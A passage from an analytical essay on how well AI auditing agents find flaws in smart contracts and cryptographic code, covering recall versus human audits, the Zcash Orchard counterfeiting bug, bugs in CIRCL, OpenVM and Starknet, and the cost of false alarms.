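The agents found 16 of these, so about 14 would remain. Calculating separately for each severity level raises the remainder to about 23, nearly all of medium severity, and puts the auditors' recall at about 61%. These estimates are rough. The true remainder could be higher, because flaws that several experts missed are probably harder than average for agents too, or lower, if agents are especially good at noticing what people overlook. Dedaub also checked only each agent's top ten findings, and its own staff judged which of the firm's missed flaws were serious.

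So a human report is an imperfect ground truth. Manual audits miss flaws partly because their budget and time are fixed, as zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* (2026) points out. In *introducing v12*, Zellic, which sells audits and was launching an AI auditor, makes the much harsher claim that major firms constantly overlooked obvious flaws such as missing access controls.

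Human reports can also contain mistakes, like the unexploitable flaws that OpenZeppelin found in EVMbench's list. In *Do We Agree on What an “Audit” Is?*, Qasse, Hamdaqa and Hjálmtýsson examined 160 reports from 26 firms and found that conventions for defining scope, labeling severity and verifying fixes vary widely. A flaw that Dedaub calls medium might be low in another firm's report, and would then drop out of a score based on "serious" flaws. Testing on another firm's audits could therefore change the recall figure even if the agent and the code's real flaws were much the same.

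### Early trials on zero-knowledge circuits

zkSecurity made a similar comparison on cryptographic code. zkSecurity's *Bug Hunt* (July 2025) describes SnarkSentinel, an experimental AI auditor for circuits written in Circom, which later became zkao. One agent surveyed the codebase and divided it into smaller areas, and other agents then searched each area for flaws. The developers ran it on open-source projects and on client projects whose audits they had just finished. They describe the results without giving counts, so there is no recall figure to compare with Dedaub's.

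The models often made mistakes about Circom itself. They tended to miss that an `assert` statement makes the honest software check a condition but doesn't constrain a dishonest prover. Even the best models answered test questions about the language correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. Adding most of Circom's documentation to the prompt helped a lot.

SnarkSentinel was very good at finding common minor errors and at comparing an implementation with its specification. It also found some critical cryptographic flaws, but for others the auditors had found, it often looked in the right area and reported something unrelated. Different runs found different flaws. Sorting out the many false alarms took more of the team's time than anything else.

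Two of the agent's near misses would be hard to score. It described one critical flaw but rated it minor. It pointed to another but dismissed it, quoting a statement in the project's documentation that 2048-bit numbers are too hard to factor. A number of that size can be easy to factor if it is a product of small primes. A lenient judge model might count both flaws as found, but a developer reading the second report would have had no reason to fix anything. The second case also shows a risk of giving agents a project's documentation, which can contain the same mistake as the code.

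SnarkSentinel's most striking find was outside the audit's scope, in a library used by the client's project. The library checks that an item belongs to a Merkle tree, a structure that summarizes a long list in one short value. At each level of the tree, a selector that should be 0 or 1 determines the order in which two values are combined. The circuit had no constraint limiting the selector to 0 or 1, so a dishonest prover could use other values to "prove" that any item was in the tree. SnarkSentinel noticed the missing constraint but didn't recognize how serious it was, and the human auditors worked that out. The library's developers already knew about the flaw and had fixed it in a newer version.

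By 2026 the tools had improved considerably. zkSecurity's *Circom-Auditor* presents a free set of instructions that makes a general coding agent split an audit among 17 subagents. The firm tested it on what appear to be the same 70 circuit flaws that Kolozyan's team used to test conventional tools:

| Agent | Flaw isolated in a small circuit | Flaw in its original codebase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 66 of 70 (94%) | 40 of 56 (71%) |
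| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 64 of 70 (91%) | 14 of 56 (25%) |

The best conventional tool found 30 of the 70 isolated flaws. zkSecurity thinks Codex did so much worse on full codebases because it could keep less code in view at once. Its runs there were also less than half as long as Claude's. The full-codebase results in the right column matter more to a developer, because nobody knows in advance which small circuit to isolate.

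The firm removed the projects' version histories and disabled web access, but it advises treating the scores as upper bounds because the flaws are public. Each result also comes from a single run. Still, 71% on original codebases is far better than one would expect from the 2025 account of SnarkSentinel.

### Finding one flaw and finding all of them

In a bug bounty, a project pays outsiders for each serious flaw they report. Mansouri uses bounties to explain why AI can do impressive security work and still be a poor substitute for an audit. A bounty hunter succeeds by finding any serious flaw in any project, but an auditor has to find as many as possible in one project and judge whether it is ready to deploy.

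Finding at least one serious flaw is much easier than finding all of them. If a project has eight serious flaws, about the average in Dedaub's audits, and an agent has an independent 45% chance of finding each one, it will find at least one more than 99% of the time but all eight only about once in 600 audits. Even with a 90% chance per flaw, it would find all eight in only 43% of audits.

A bounty hunter can also move on when a project yields nothing. An agent with a 2% chance of finding a serious flaw in any given project has an 87% chance of finding at least one across 100 projects. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Grego AI earned a $250,000 bounty for a flaw that could have let an attacker drain $27.7 million. The company calls it the largest bounty ever paid for a flaw found entirely by AI. Readers can't estimate the system's recall from this payout without knowing how many projects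 it searched and what it missed in them. The system also discards any suspected flaw that it can't reproduce. This suits a bounty hunter, who loses only a possible payment, but an auditor who did the same would leave some real flaws out of the report.

Nethermind also ran AuditAgent, on July 16, 2025, on a contract belonging to ResupplyFi, a lending project that had lost $9.8 million in a theft nineteen days earlier. The tool flagged the faulty exchange-rate calculation that had allowed the theft. Nethermind suggests that running it earlier could have prevented the loss. That may be true, but the firm chose a contract already known to be flawed, and a tool that finds 43% of high-severity flaws will produce many such examples.

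Attackers, like bounty hunters, need only one flaw and can choose their target. zkSecurity makes this point about its own AI auditors, which found real vulnerabilities in deployed cryptographic code but missed others that the firm found later. It calls the misses irrelevant to both attackers and defenders. That seems right for attackers, but a defender who fixes most flaws can still lose everything through one that was missed.

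### Auditors and agents together

Dedaub's eight audits date from before its auditors used AI, so the experiment compares people alone with agents alone. Many developers now hire auditors who use agents, a combination the experiment didn't test. The 16 extra flaws suggest that auditors with agents would find more than auditors alone. But agents could make auditors less careful or take up their time with false alarms, and Dedaub's study can't show how much either would matter.

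*Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026), from Trail of Bits, describes how the firm used both agents and human auditors to review part of Miden, a zkVM with its own assembly language and almost no developer tools. In the six months before the review began, the firm had agents build the missing tools, including one that translates the assembly code into a more readable form and another that scans it for suspicious patterns. The tools helped the auditors find flaws, including a failure to check a value supplied by the prover. A dishonest prover could have exploited this to forge signatures and steal from account holders.

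The agents here made the auditors' search for flaws easier. Counting only the flaws in an agent's report would not measure this benefit. Nobody audited the same code without the tools, so it is unclear how many of these flaws the auditors would have found anyway.

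## Flaws found in deployed cryptographic code

AI auditors have also found previously unknown flaws in cryptographic code already in use. The most serious public case is the counterfeiting flaw in Zcash's Orchard pool.

### The Orchard flaw

Orchard hides who is paying whom and how much, so the network checks a zero-knowledge proof instead of the payment itself. To spend a private coin, called a note, its owner publishes a nullifier, a kind of serial number computed from the note and a secret key. The network rejects repeated nullifiers to stop anyone from spending a note twice. This works only if the proof's circuit forces the owner to use the key that belongs to the note.

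To check this, the circuit multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a secret number and compares the result with a value in the note. A fast middle stage of the multiplication works with its own copies of the point. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), the constraints forced these copies to equal each other, but nothing forced them to equal the real point. In simplified form, with B for the real point:

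```
intended:  result = a·B + b·B
enforced:  result = a·B + b·B′     (the prover chooses B′)
```

A dishonest prover could choose B′ so that a wrong key passed the check. Each wrong key gave a new nullifier, so the prover could spend the same note repeatedly. They could also steal someone else's note if they knew its contents, which they could learn, for instance, by breaking into the software that accompanies a hardware wallet. The honest software always copied the real point, so ordinary tests passed, as they do for the circuit that accepts 2 × 5 = 100.

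The flaw went live on May 31, 2022, and remained in the code for almost exactly four years. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) describes how Taylor Hornby found it. Shielded Labs, one of the groups that develop Zcash, had hired him in April 2026 to look for vulnerabilities in the protocol. Hornby, a security engineer who already knew Zcash well, used a scaffold and prompts he had built himself. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28. Hornby used it in a "highly targeted" review of the Orchard circuit and found the flaw the next day, which the security writer Bruce Schneier called "fast enough to be embarrassing" (Schneier, 2026, *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*). With the model's help, Hornby then wrote a complete exploit, which produced counterfeit coins on a private test network.

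Hornby's contribution is hard to separate from the model's. He had been using AI tools on Zcash since April and found the flaw a day after the new model came out, which suggests that the model mattered. But he may have spent the earlier weeks on other parts of the protocol. Least Authority, a security firm, ran a separate AI-assisted audit of Zcash code with models older than Opus 4.8. It reported 20 findings in three codebases, one of which contained the flaw, and rated none critical. Zcash's developers credit the discovery to Hornby, so this audit probably missed the flaw. The older models could explain this, but the firm also had limited time and says it would like to focus future reviews on the most security-critical parts, as Hornby's review already did.

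### Fixing it, and finding out whether anyone had used it

Hornby reported the flaw just before midnight on May 29 to Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), whose engineers confirmed it within hours. The fix was a constraint tying the first copy of the point to the real one. *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* explains that releasing the fix immediately would have shown attackers where to look, so developers first released an update that blocked all Orchard transactions. The block took effect late on June 1, and the corrected circuit went live shortly after midnight on June 3.

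Nobody can tell from the blockchain whether anyone had already used the flaw to counterfeit coins, because a false nullifier looks just like a genuine one. Wilcox and colleagues think counterfeiting is unlikely to have happened, since few people had the skill to find the flaw. Their argument is reasonable, but it relies on a guess about attackers' abilities.

Wilcox and colleagues say that an attacker could have created unlimited counterfeit coins within Orchard, but Zcash's "turnstile" rule limits the possible damage by preventing more coins from leaving a pool than entered it. Suppose people deposited 100 coins, and a forger created 40 more and withdrew them. The honest holders would still appear to own 100 coins but could withdraw only 60. Zcash's total supply would not change, and the last people to withdraw would bear the loss.

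In July 2026, Zcash opened a new pool called Ironwood and restricted Orchard to withdrawals (The Block, *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability*). About 11% of Orchard's balance moved to the new pool in the first two days, according to Galaxy, a digital-asset investment firm. Reaching Orchard's withdrawal limit while holders still have coins to withdraw would be evidence of counterfeiting.

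If there is no shortfall, that will be weaker evidence that nobody used the flaw. ZODL's *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?* explains that some owners have probably lost their keys, so some coins will never leave. If 5 of the 100 deposited coins are lost, a forger could withdraw 5 counterfeit ones without pushing total withdrawals above 100. Theft wouldn't create a shortfall either, since it only changes who withdraws the coins.

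The Tachyon Foundation also paid for another audit of the corrected code. zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* (2026) reports that a week's review by two consultants found nothing that endangered the deployed protocol. The firm's AI auditor, zkao, flagged two weaknesses in reusable components, but neither affects Orchard's use of them. At the client's request, the review excluded components that Orchard doesn't use, including a SHA-256 hash component that zkSecurity says has serious soundness problems.

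### Seven bugs in Cloudflare's library

*AI meets Cryptography* (Chaliasos, Pham and the False Witness team, 2026), a three-part series published by zkSecurity in July 2026, describes bugs that the firm's AI tools found in open-source cryptographic libraries. The firm has a commercial interest in the results, but the developers of each library fixed the bugs described.

In the first part, Chaliasos and Pham report seven bugs in CIRCL, an experimental library from the internet company Cloudflare. Their team gave general models "skills", written instructions from their firm's experts. With these, Claude Opus 4.6 found five bugs and GPT-5.3 found one. The team then ran zkao on CIRCL and found the seventh. People checked each bug, worked out whether anyone could exploit it and reported it to Cloudflare. Chaliasos and Pham don't say how long the bugs had been there.

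| Bug | AI's rating | Cloudflare's rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared RSA keys: rounding produces wrong key shares | Critical | Low |
| Equality proof: the prover sets the security level | High | Low |
| Combined signatures: no check for repeated messages | Medium | High |
| Equality proof: the hash ignores minus signs | High | Low |
| Encryption with a pre-shared key: a missing key is accepted | Medium | Medium |
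| Shared RSA keys: overflow and rounding corrupt signatures | High | Medium |
| Attribute-based encryption: one condition is enough where two should be required | Critical | Critical |

The minus-sign bug came from two details that are harmless on their own. The proof is meant to show that two pairs of numbers share the same secret exponent. The verifier hashes the statement to get a challenge c, then raises g, which is part of the statement, to the power c. The hashing code dropped minus signs, so g and −g gave the same challenge. When c is even, (−g)^c equals g^c. So about half the time, an honest proof about g would also pass as a proof of a false statement about −g. A reviewer who checked the hashing and the algebra separately could easily have missed this.

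The attribute-based encryption bug was a simple coding mistake with much worse consequences. This kind of encryption lets someone write a message that only people with certain attributes can read, such as those who work in finance and are in the US. When a policy requires two attributes, the code should split a secret into two random parts that add up to it. A secret of 10 might become 7 and 3, but CIRCL's code produced 10 and 0. These still add up to 10, so everyone entitled to read a message could, and nothing seemed wrong. But the library also adds a hidden condition to every policy, which every user's key meets, and that condition received the whole secret, so any user could read any message.

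### Disagreements about severity

The AI rated four of the seven CIRCL bugs as more severe than Cloudflare did, one as less severe and two the same. It rated five of the bugs high or critical, but Cloudflare rated only one of those five that severe. A Cloudflare developer who read only those five would have missed the signature bug, which Cloudflare rated high.

In that case the agent noticed that the code didn't check for repeated messages and named the resulting attack, which lets someone forge a combined signature in a victim's name. But it lowered the rating because the specification leaves the check to whoever uses the library. Chaliasos and Pham had reported the bug to Cloudflare as critical.

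Cloudflare's ratings come from its bounty program, which considers whether a bug affects Cloudflare's own services, so they aren't a neutral standard. Cloudflare rated the bug that let the prover set the security level as low, even though it made false proofs easy to produce. A company that relied on that proof would probably agree with the AI's rating of high. The comparison shows that an AI's rating is a poor guide to what one developer will consider urgent, but it is weaker evidence that the AI misunderstood the bugs.

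### OpenVM and the reports that led nowhere

The second part of the series, zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 2*, reports a failure as well as a success. The firm scanned OpenVM, a zkVM, with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3, first with a simple prompt and then with the expert-written skills. It repeated the scans when Opus 4.7 and Codex 5.4 came out. The models confidently rated several findings high or critical. Those findings described the code accurately, but none was exploitable.

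zkSecurity then ran zkao for more than nine and a half hours. It returned many findings, and a quick look through them turned up a critical soundness bug in a library for programs that run on OpenVM. The library checks pairings, operations on elliptic-curve points that many signature and proof systems rely on. The full check is expensive, so the library asks the prover for two extra values, c and u, and tests a cheaper equation:

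```
f · u = c^λ
```

Here f comes from the points, and λ is a fixed exponent. The equation is a valid check only if u belongs to a restricted set of numbers. The library didn't verify that u was in this set, so a dishonest prover could choose a u that made the equation true for any f. They could then forge signatures or proofs that an OpenVM program was supposed to verify. The proving system itself was sound, and programs that didn't use the library were unaffected. OpenVM's developers agreed that the bug was critical and fixed it in version 1.6.0 by checking that three of u's components are zero.

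zkSecurity attributes the general models' failure to the way they divide up a codebase. Each subagent examines one module, but two modules can each be secure and still be insecure in combination. This may well be true of zkVMs in general. It doesn't explain this bug very well, though, because the missing check belonged in a single function. The condition on u comes from the academic paper that describes the shortcut, and zkao found the bug with a procedure that compares code with the research behind it. That seems a better explanation, and it fits Anthropic's experiment with logic bugs, in which the model found nearly every violation once it knew the rule. zkao also had a long run, and the firm doesn't say how long the general models had.

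### Thirty findings in bron-crypto

The third part covers bron-crypto, a library from Bron Labs for keys that several parties share. Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 took turns auditing the code and checking each other's findings. zkSecurity ended up with 30 findings and describes the four its experts validated. Bron Labs fixed the rest before zkSecurity had time to check them. The share of valid findings could therefore be anywhere from 13% (4 of 30) to 100%. The fixes suggest that many of the others were real, but developers also change code that isn't dangerous.

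The four confirmed bugs were all simple slips:

- The code for creating shared keys should have computed 3x′ + x″ but computed x′ + 3x″. This left some parties with wrong encrypted shares, so a wallet might be unable to sign transactions and its funds would be stuck.
- A hash function forgot earlier parts of a message when a program supplied it in pieces.
- A test of whether a point lies on an elliptic curve gave the opposite of the right answer. An attacker could exploit this to extract a private key from other software that used the test, but bron-crypto's own protocols didn't use it.
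- A function that should have tested for zero tested for one.

The AI rated the first three bugs higher than Bron Labs did and gave the last the same rating. zkSecurity calls these "typo" bugs and says older models in popular scaffolds can find such mistakes. They are evidence that obvious errors survive in published cryptographic libraries, but not that agents can find subtle ones.

The firm also reports that repeated runs with the same model and a similar prompt found roughly the same bugs, so running the same setup more than a few times adds little. This seems to conflict with zkSecurity's earlier description of a single scan as "a coin flip", and with different runs of SnarkSentinel finding different flaws. Both can be true if bugs differ enough in difficulty. An easy bug with a 95% chance of being found in each run will appear in almost every report, while a hard one with a 5% chance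 has only a 40% chance of appearing at least once in ten runs. Someone who sees the same list three times could reasonably conclude that few easy bugs remain, but would have learned little about the hard ones. zkSecurity gives no counts for the repeated runs, so it isn't clear how closely they agreed.

### A days-old flaw in Starknet's proof system

Starknet is a network that processes transactions separately from Ethereum and sends Ethereum a proof that they followed the rules. In July 2026 it held about $400 million in user assets. In *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet’s zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor*, Sun (2026) reports that an AI auditor built by his company, Axiom, found a soundness bug in the software that produces and checks these proofs.

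The software divides a computation among several components, each of which contributes a total. If the computation is valid, the totals add up to zero. Suppose the totals should be 5, −3 and −2, but a false computation gives 5, −3 and 1. The verifier would reject it because the sum is 3. But the software did not bind the prover to the real value of one of the totals, so the prover could replace the 1 with −2 to bring the sum back to zero, and the verifier would accept the false computation.

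People seem to have steered this search less than the others. According to Sun, the auditor ran on its own from a general prompt to investigate the code, with no hint about where to look. But it had access to Axiom's private collection of past security problems and false alarms from reviews of OpenVM, so human experts had contributed indirectly. Several agents proposed vulnerabilities, discarded the doubtful ones and tried to demonstrate the rest. For this bug, they produced a proof of a wrong multiplication, and both of the system's unmodified verifiers accepted it.

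Axiom reported the bug on June 5, 2026. StarkWare, the company behind Starknet, fixed it soon afterwards and paid a bounty. Only an authorized prover can submit proofs to Starknet, so an outsider couldn't have used the bug to steal funds.

The version that zkSecurity audited in July 2025 had the necessary checks, but a rewrite in June 2026 removed them, so the bug was at most five days old when Axiom reported it. Sun originally wrote that the bug had existed since StarkWare published the code and had survived zkSecurity's audit. Axiom corrected this in August after zkSecurity objected. The case is evidence for running an auditor every time the code changes, since the earlier audit couldn't have covered a later rewrite, but it doesn't show whether the auditor can find flaws that experts have missed for years. StarkWare had also formally verified some of its circuits, but that didn't prevent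 the mistake.

### What the discoveries leave out

The Orchard case is strong evidence that an expert with an AI model can find a serious flaw that other experts missed for years. The minus-sign and pairing bugs are good evidence that agents can recognize why a missing check matters, even when the mathematics is quite specialized.

But such cases can make human auditors look worse than they are. Any old flaw in code that people have reviewed is one that they missed, and the flaws they caught before release are no longer there for an agent to miss. Someone who looked only at flaws in released code could conclude that agents are better than people even if people had caught 95% of the original flaws and the agents would have caught half.

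zkSecurity doesn't say how many bugs its AI auditors missed and the firm found later, so their recall is unknown. If it had later found three more in CIRCL, for example, recall there would be at most 7 out of 10. The published results already include one serious miss. The general models that found six bugs in CIRCL did not report the seventh, the only one that Cloudflare rated critical. They may have noticed the faulty line and dismissed it, which Chaliasos and Pham say many models would do.

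Precision is just as uncertain. zkSecurity scanned more than 200 cryptographic projects and collected over 1,000 possible bugs, of which the three articles describe 12. The firm hasn't had time to check most of the others, so dividing 12 by 1,000 to get a precision of 1.2% would be unfair. It checked popular and well-maintained projects first, so the confirmed bugs aren't a random sample either.

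Companies also have little reason to publish searches that found nothing. Suppose one firm's agent finds 5% of serious flaws and scans 400 projects with one serious flaw each. The firm would announce 20 discoveries. A second firm whose agent finds 60% and scans 10 such projects would announce 6. The first firm's record would look much more impressive, but its agent would be far less useful to a developer who wanted to know whether a particular program was safe.

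The failures described here are public mostly because someone later found the flaws. zkSecurity reported the general models' poor results on OpenVM when it announced zkao's findings there, and it might not have published an article if zkao had found nothing either. The firm normally ran zkao only on projects where the simpler tools had already found a real bug, but it made an exception for OpenVM. There is therefore little evidence about how zkao performs on code where those tools find nothing, which is what a developer who had already used them would most want to know.

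Axiom's record has a similar gap, because neither Axiom nor zkSecurity says whether the company's auditor had examined the pairing library before zkao found the bug there. Axiom built the auditor to search OpenVM continuously, and Sun says it works well on the company's own code. If it had already examined the library, the bug would be a useful example of a flaw it missed.

Some of this information may emerge as other people find flaws in the 200 projects that zkSecurity scanned. The firm could then check which of those flaws were present at the time of the scan and whether its tools had reported them. If outsiders found 50 such flaws and the tools had reported 20 of them, recall on those flaws would be 40%. This figure would still leave out flaws that nobody finds.

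## False alarms and the cost of checking them

zkSecurity is not the only company with more AI findings than people to check them. Anthropic ran its Claude Mythos Preview model on 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them by late May 2026 and judged 1,726 (90.8%) to be real. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119. If Anthropic sent the most promising ones out first, the share of real flaws among the rest is lower.

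These figures partly address a complaint Bruce Schneier and David Lie made in April. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, they wrote that nobody could judge the model from its best discoveries without knowing how often it flagged safe code.

Other users saw more false alarms. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), the security company Palo Alto Networks had a false positive rate of about 30% with Mythos and two other models. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, said Mythos found one low-severity bug in curl, along with several false alarms and an issue the project considered insignificant. Many people have reviewed curl over the years, so it probably had few flaws left to find, which alone can make precision low.

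### Why rare flaws make precision hard

Suppose a team makes 1,000 code changes, of which 10 are flawed. An auditor catches 80% of the flawed changes and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

```
real alarms  = 0.80 × 10  = 8
false alarms = 0.05 × 990 = 49.5
precision    = 8 / 57.5   = 14%
```

About six out of seven alarms are false, even though the auditor raises no alarm on 95% of the clean changes. If the same auditor reviewed a test set of 500 flawed and 500 clean changes, it would raise 400 real alarms and 25 false ones, for a precision of 94%. Precision measured on a test set where half the samples are flawed is therefore a poor estimate of precision in a codebase where 1% are.

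The auditor could wrongly flag only 8 of the 990 clean changes in the original 1,000, or 0.8%, if half of its alarms were to be real. The models in Mahmud's hardware test rejected about 22% of correct designs. At that rate, the team would get 218 false alarms, and fewer than 4% of the auditor's alarms would be real.

Knowing that the auditor didn't flag a change is still useful, because the chance that the change is flawed falls from 1% to about 0.2%. But if the team gets tired of false alarms and stops reading the alarms, it will also miss the 8 that are real.

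### Trading missed flaws for false alarms

Like CriticGPT when it wrote longer reviews, an auditor that reports weaker suspicions will usually find more real flaws and raise more false alarms. Nethermind's tool, AuditAgent, first collects suspected flaws and then discards those that fail a series of checks. Nethermind's *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) gives its results on EVMbench before and after this filter, from which the last two rows follow:

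| | Before the filter | After the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Findings | 3,230 | 798 |
| Recall on the 120 listed flaws | 74% | 67% |
| Findings per repository | 81 | 20 |
| Findings per listed flaw found | 36 | 10 |

The filter removed 2,432 findings and, with them, about 8 of the listed flaws. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each finding, checking the removed ones would take about 600 hours, or more than 70 hours for each listed flaw recovered.

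Nethermind says that the filter cut false positives by 75%, but that figure is the drop in all findings. Nethermind notes in the same article that EVMbench lists only some of the real flaws in each repository, so these results don't show how many of the removed findings were false.

The trade-off between precision and recall applies to one auditor at different settings, but a better auditor can improve both. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested many models on a web flaw that lets a user open someone else's records by changing an ID. In *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, Claude Mythos had 80% precision and 13.9% recall, while the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra had 83.3% precision and 29.4% recall.

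### Finding bugs in correct programs

False alarms do more damage when a model also acts on them. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) gave models short C++ programs that people had submitted to programming contests, some correct and some faulty. Each model looked for bugs and fixed what it found, then repeated the process on the new version with no record of its earlier edits. The researchers used hidden tests to check whether each version was correct.

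They tried two ways of editing. The model either rewrote the whole file or replaced one short passage at a time. These are the rates per round with random variation in the models' output turned off. The first column of figures is for runs that began with a correct program, and the second is for runs that began with a faulty one:

| Model and type of edit | Correct versions broken | Faulty versions repaired |
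| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, short edits | 29.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | 16.5% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, short edits | 42.4% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, whole file | 9.9% | 1.9% |

With random variation turned on, short edits still did far more harm than good, but all the whole-file rates were below 2%. Wang-Lin and colleagues describe the rates of damage and repair as similar for whole-file edits. Equal rates would still do net harm in a mostly correct codebase. If 900 of 1,000 programs are correct, and a round of edits breaks 10% of the correct programs and repairs 10% of the flawed ones, it breaks 90 programs and repairs 10.

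Some runs never reached a stable version of the code. In one, the model removed a "+ 1" from a length calculation, then decided in the next round that it should be there and put it back. A program that keeps asking a model to fix bugs until the model finds none could repeat this forever.

These were small models, already old in 2026. They had no description of the contest problem and couldn't run tests, so they had to guess what each program was for. A current agent with a specification and a test suite would probably do much better.

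The researchers also found a pattern in Qwen's internal activity that tracks whether the model treats a program as buggy. Suppressing it stopped the model from editing, so every correct program stayed correct but none of the buggy ones were fixed. Strengthening it often made the model try to replace lines that weren't in the program.

### One false finding out of 838

Much stronger agents produced almost no false findings in *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (Momeu and Sen, 2026), a study of packages that let Rust programs use C libraries. In Rust, "unsound" refers to memory errors, not false proofs. In one unsound package, a function returns text stored in memory that the C library frees on the next call, so a program can read that memory after it has been freed.

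Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran 24 audits of the git2 package with various instructions, for a total of $87. They reported 838 findings. A judge model, Claude Fable 5.2, rated 1 of them false, 9 unclear and 46 real but trivial.

No person graded the findings. A second model graded 50 random ones and rated none false, which is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. But that model was Opus 5.5 itself, so the developers' reactions are better evidence. Momeu and Sen later audited 19 packages and reported 78 findings. The developers have fixed 24 and rejected none, though the other 54 are still open.

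The researchers chose git2 because they knew it had many defects, which makes high precision easier to achieve. So they also ran six audits on a package in which they had found few, and told the agents to find 25 new defects. The agents filed only one or two findings per audit, and the judge rated none false. So precision stayed high even when real defects were rare and the agents had been told to find many.

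This may not apply to smart contracts or proof circuits. Rust has a fairly clear rule for what counts as unsound, and an agent can show a violation by writing a safe program that causes a memory error. Whether a contract rounds in the right direction, however, depends on what its developers intended.

A true finding can also take a lot of work to use. Momeu and Sen wanted each report to describe one defect, include the output of a program that demonstrated it and claim no more than that output supported. When the agents weren't given these rules, 17% to 51% of their findings met them, depending on the model and the other instructions, compared with 74% to 81% when they were. The reports that failed usually lacked evidence or described several defects. In one audit, an agent split a single defect into ten reports.

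The stricter standard also led Claude to dismiss more real defects. With the full instructions, Claude set aside 91 suspected defects, and the judge disagreed with 28 of those decisions, mostly because the defects were real. Without the instructions, Claude set aside 124, and the judge disagreed with 13.

### Valid bugs and bugs worth reporting

A property-based test checks a rule on many generated inputs. For example, decoding an encoded message should always return the original. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent using Claude Opus 4.1 read Python code, work out what rules the code should obey, test them and report bugs. Most of the researchers were affiliated with Anthropic. The agent examined 933 modules in 100 popular packages and filed 984 reports.

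Claude then scored the reports, and the researchers checked 50 chosen at random from the top 80%. They judged 28 (56%) to be valid bugs and 16 (32%) to be both valid and worth reporting to the developers. Because the sample left out the lowest-scoring 20%, precision across all 984 reports was probably lower.

The researchers often disagreed about which reports were valid. Two of them graded each report independently, and their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They resolved their disagreements through discussion.

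Ranking the reports helped a lot in separating valid bugs from false alarms. Claude scored the reports again with improved criteria, and 21 received full marks. Of these, 18 (86%) were valid and 17 (81%) were also worth reporting. But if 56% of the roughly 790 reports in the top 80% were valid, the agent had found about 440 valid bugs, and the 21 top-ranked reports contained only 4% of them. A developer could find more by reading further down the list, but a smaller share of those reports would be valid.

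The agent cost $5.56 per report, or $9.93 per valid bug, not counting the time people spent checking. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, reports that Anthropic later sent high-priority bugs to three paid experts, who spent an average of one hour on each bug. The company dropped any bug that one of the experts was unsure about. If an expert hour costs $100, checking a report costs 18 times as much as producing it, and the total is about $190 per valid bug at 56% precision.

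One good find was in NumPy, a widely used mathematics library, where a function that should return only positive random numbers sometimes returned negative ones. The researchers also reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter returned dates that weren't Sundays. The developers replied that this was intended, because the function can use the older Julian calendar. The researchers had picked this report as one of their five most interesting, so they had made the same mistake as the agent, despite being careful reviewers from outside the project.

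### Running several auditors

In November 2026, the software supply-chain company Echo published a comparison of Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on the same three open-source projects. According to *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026), the models produced 446 findings. Echo removed repeats, false alarms, documented behavior and problems in code that an attacker couldn't reach, which left 121 distinct potential issues. One of these was found by all three models, 20 by two models and 100 by only one.

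Low overlap suggests that many issues remain undiscovered. If two models search independently and all N issues are equally easy to find, the expected number on both lists is the product of the lists' lengths divided by N. The three models made 143 finds in total (100 + 2 × 20 + 3), or about 48 each. The 20 issues found by two models count as one shared find each, and the issue found by all three counts once for each of the three pairs:

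```
shared finds = 3 × 48 × 48 / N = 20 + 3 = 23
N            = 3 × 48 × 48 / 23 ≈ 300
```

On these assumptions, the three models together missed more than half of the issues. But some of the 100 issues that only one model found may be false alarms, which make the overlap between models look smaller. Echo used automated testing to check the 55 issues that the models had rated high or critical, and the tests confirmed 31 as high severity.

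The models may also differ less than the comparison suggests. Momeu and Sen found large differences between runs of the same model. Three DeepSeek audits without special instructions found 23 previously unreported defects in total, but none appeared in all three. With full instructions, three Claude audits found 26 such defects in total and three DeepSeek audits found 25, with 18 in common. Mitchell doesn't mention repeated runs in Echo's comparison, so two runs of the same model might have overlapped almost as little as runs of different models did.

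Some evidence supports adding a second company's model. In *LLM Code Reviews*, this raised the share of defects covered from 33.6% to 57.1%, and further models added less. But that study had no identical repeat runs either, so it's unclear whether running the first model again would have worked as well.

A team with two auditors can investigate every alarm or only those that both raise. Suppose the team from the 1,000-change example has two auditors that are equally good and make unrelated mistakes:

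| Which changes the team investigates | Flawed changes caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by its only auditor | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| Flagged by at least one of two | 9.6 | 96.5 | 9% |
| Flagged by both | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |

Requiring agreement appears to work very well in this example, but it would have discarded 100 of the 121 issues that Echo's three models reported, including any real flaws that only one model found. It also works less well when auditors make the same mistake, for instance because both rely on the same incorrect comment in the code.

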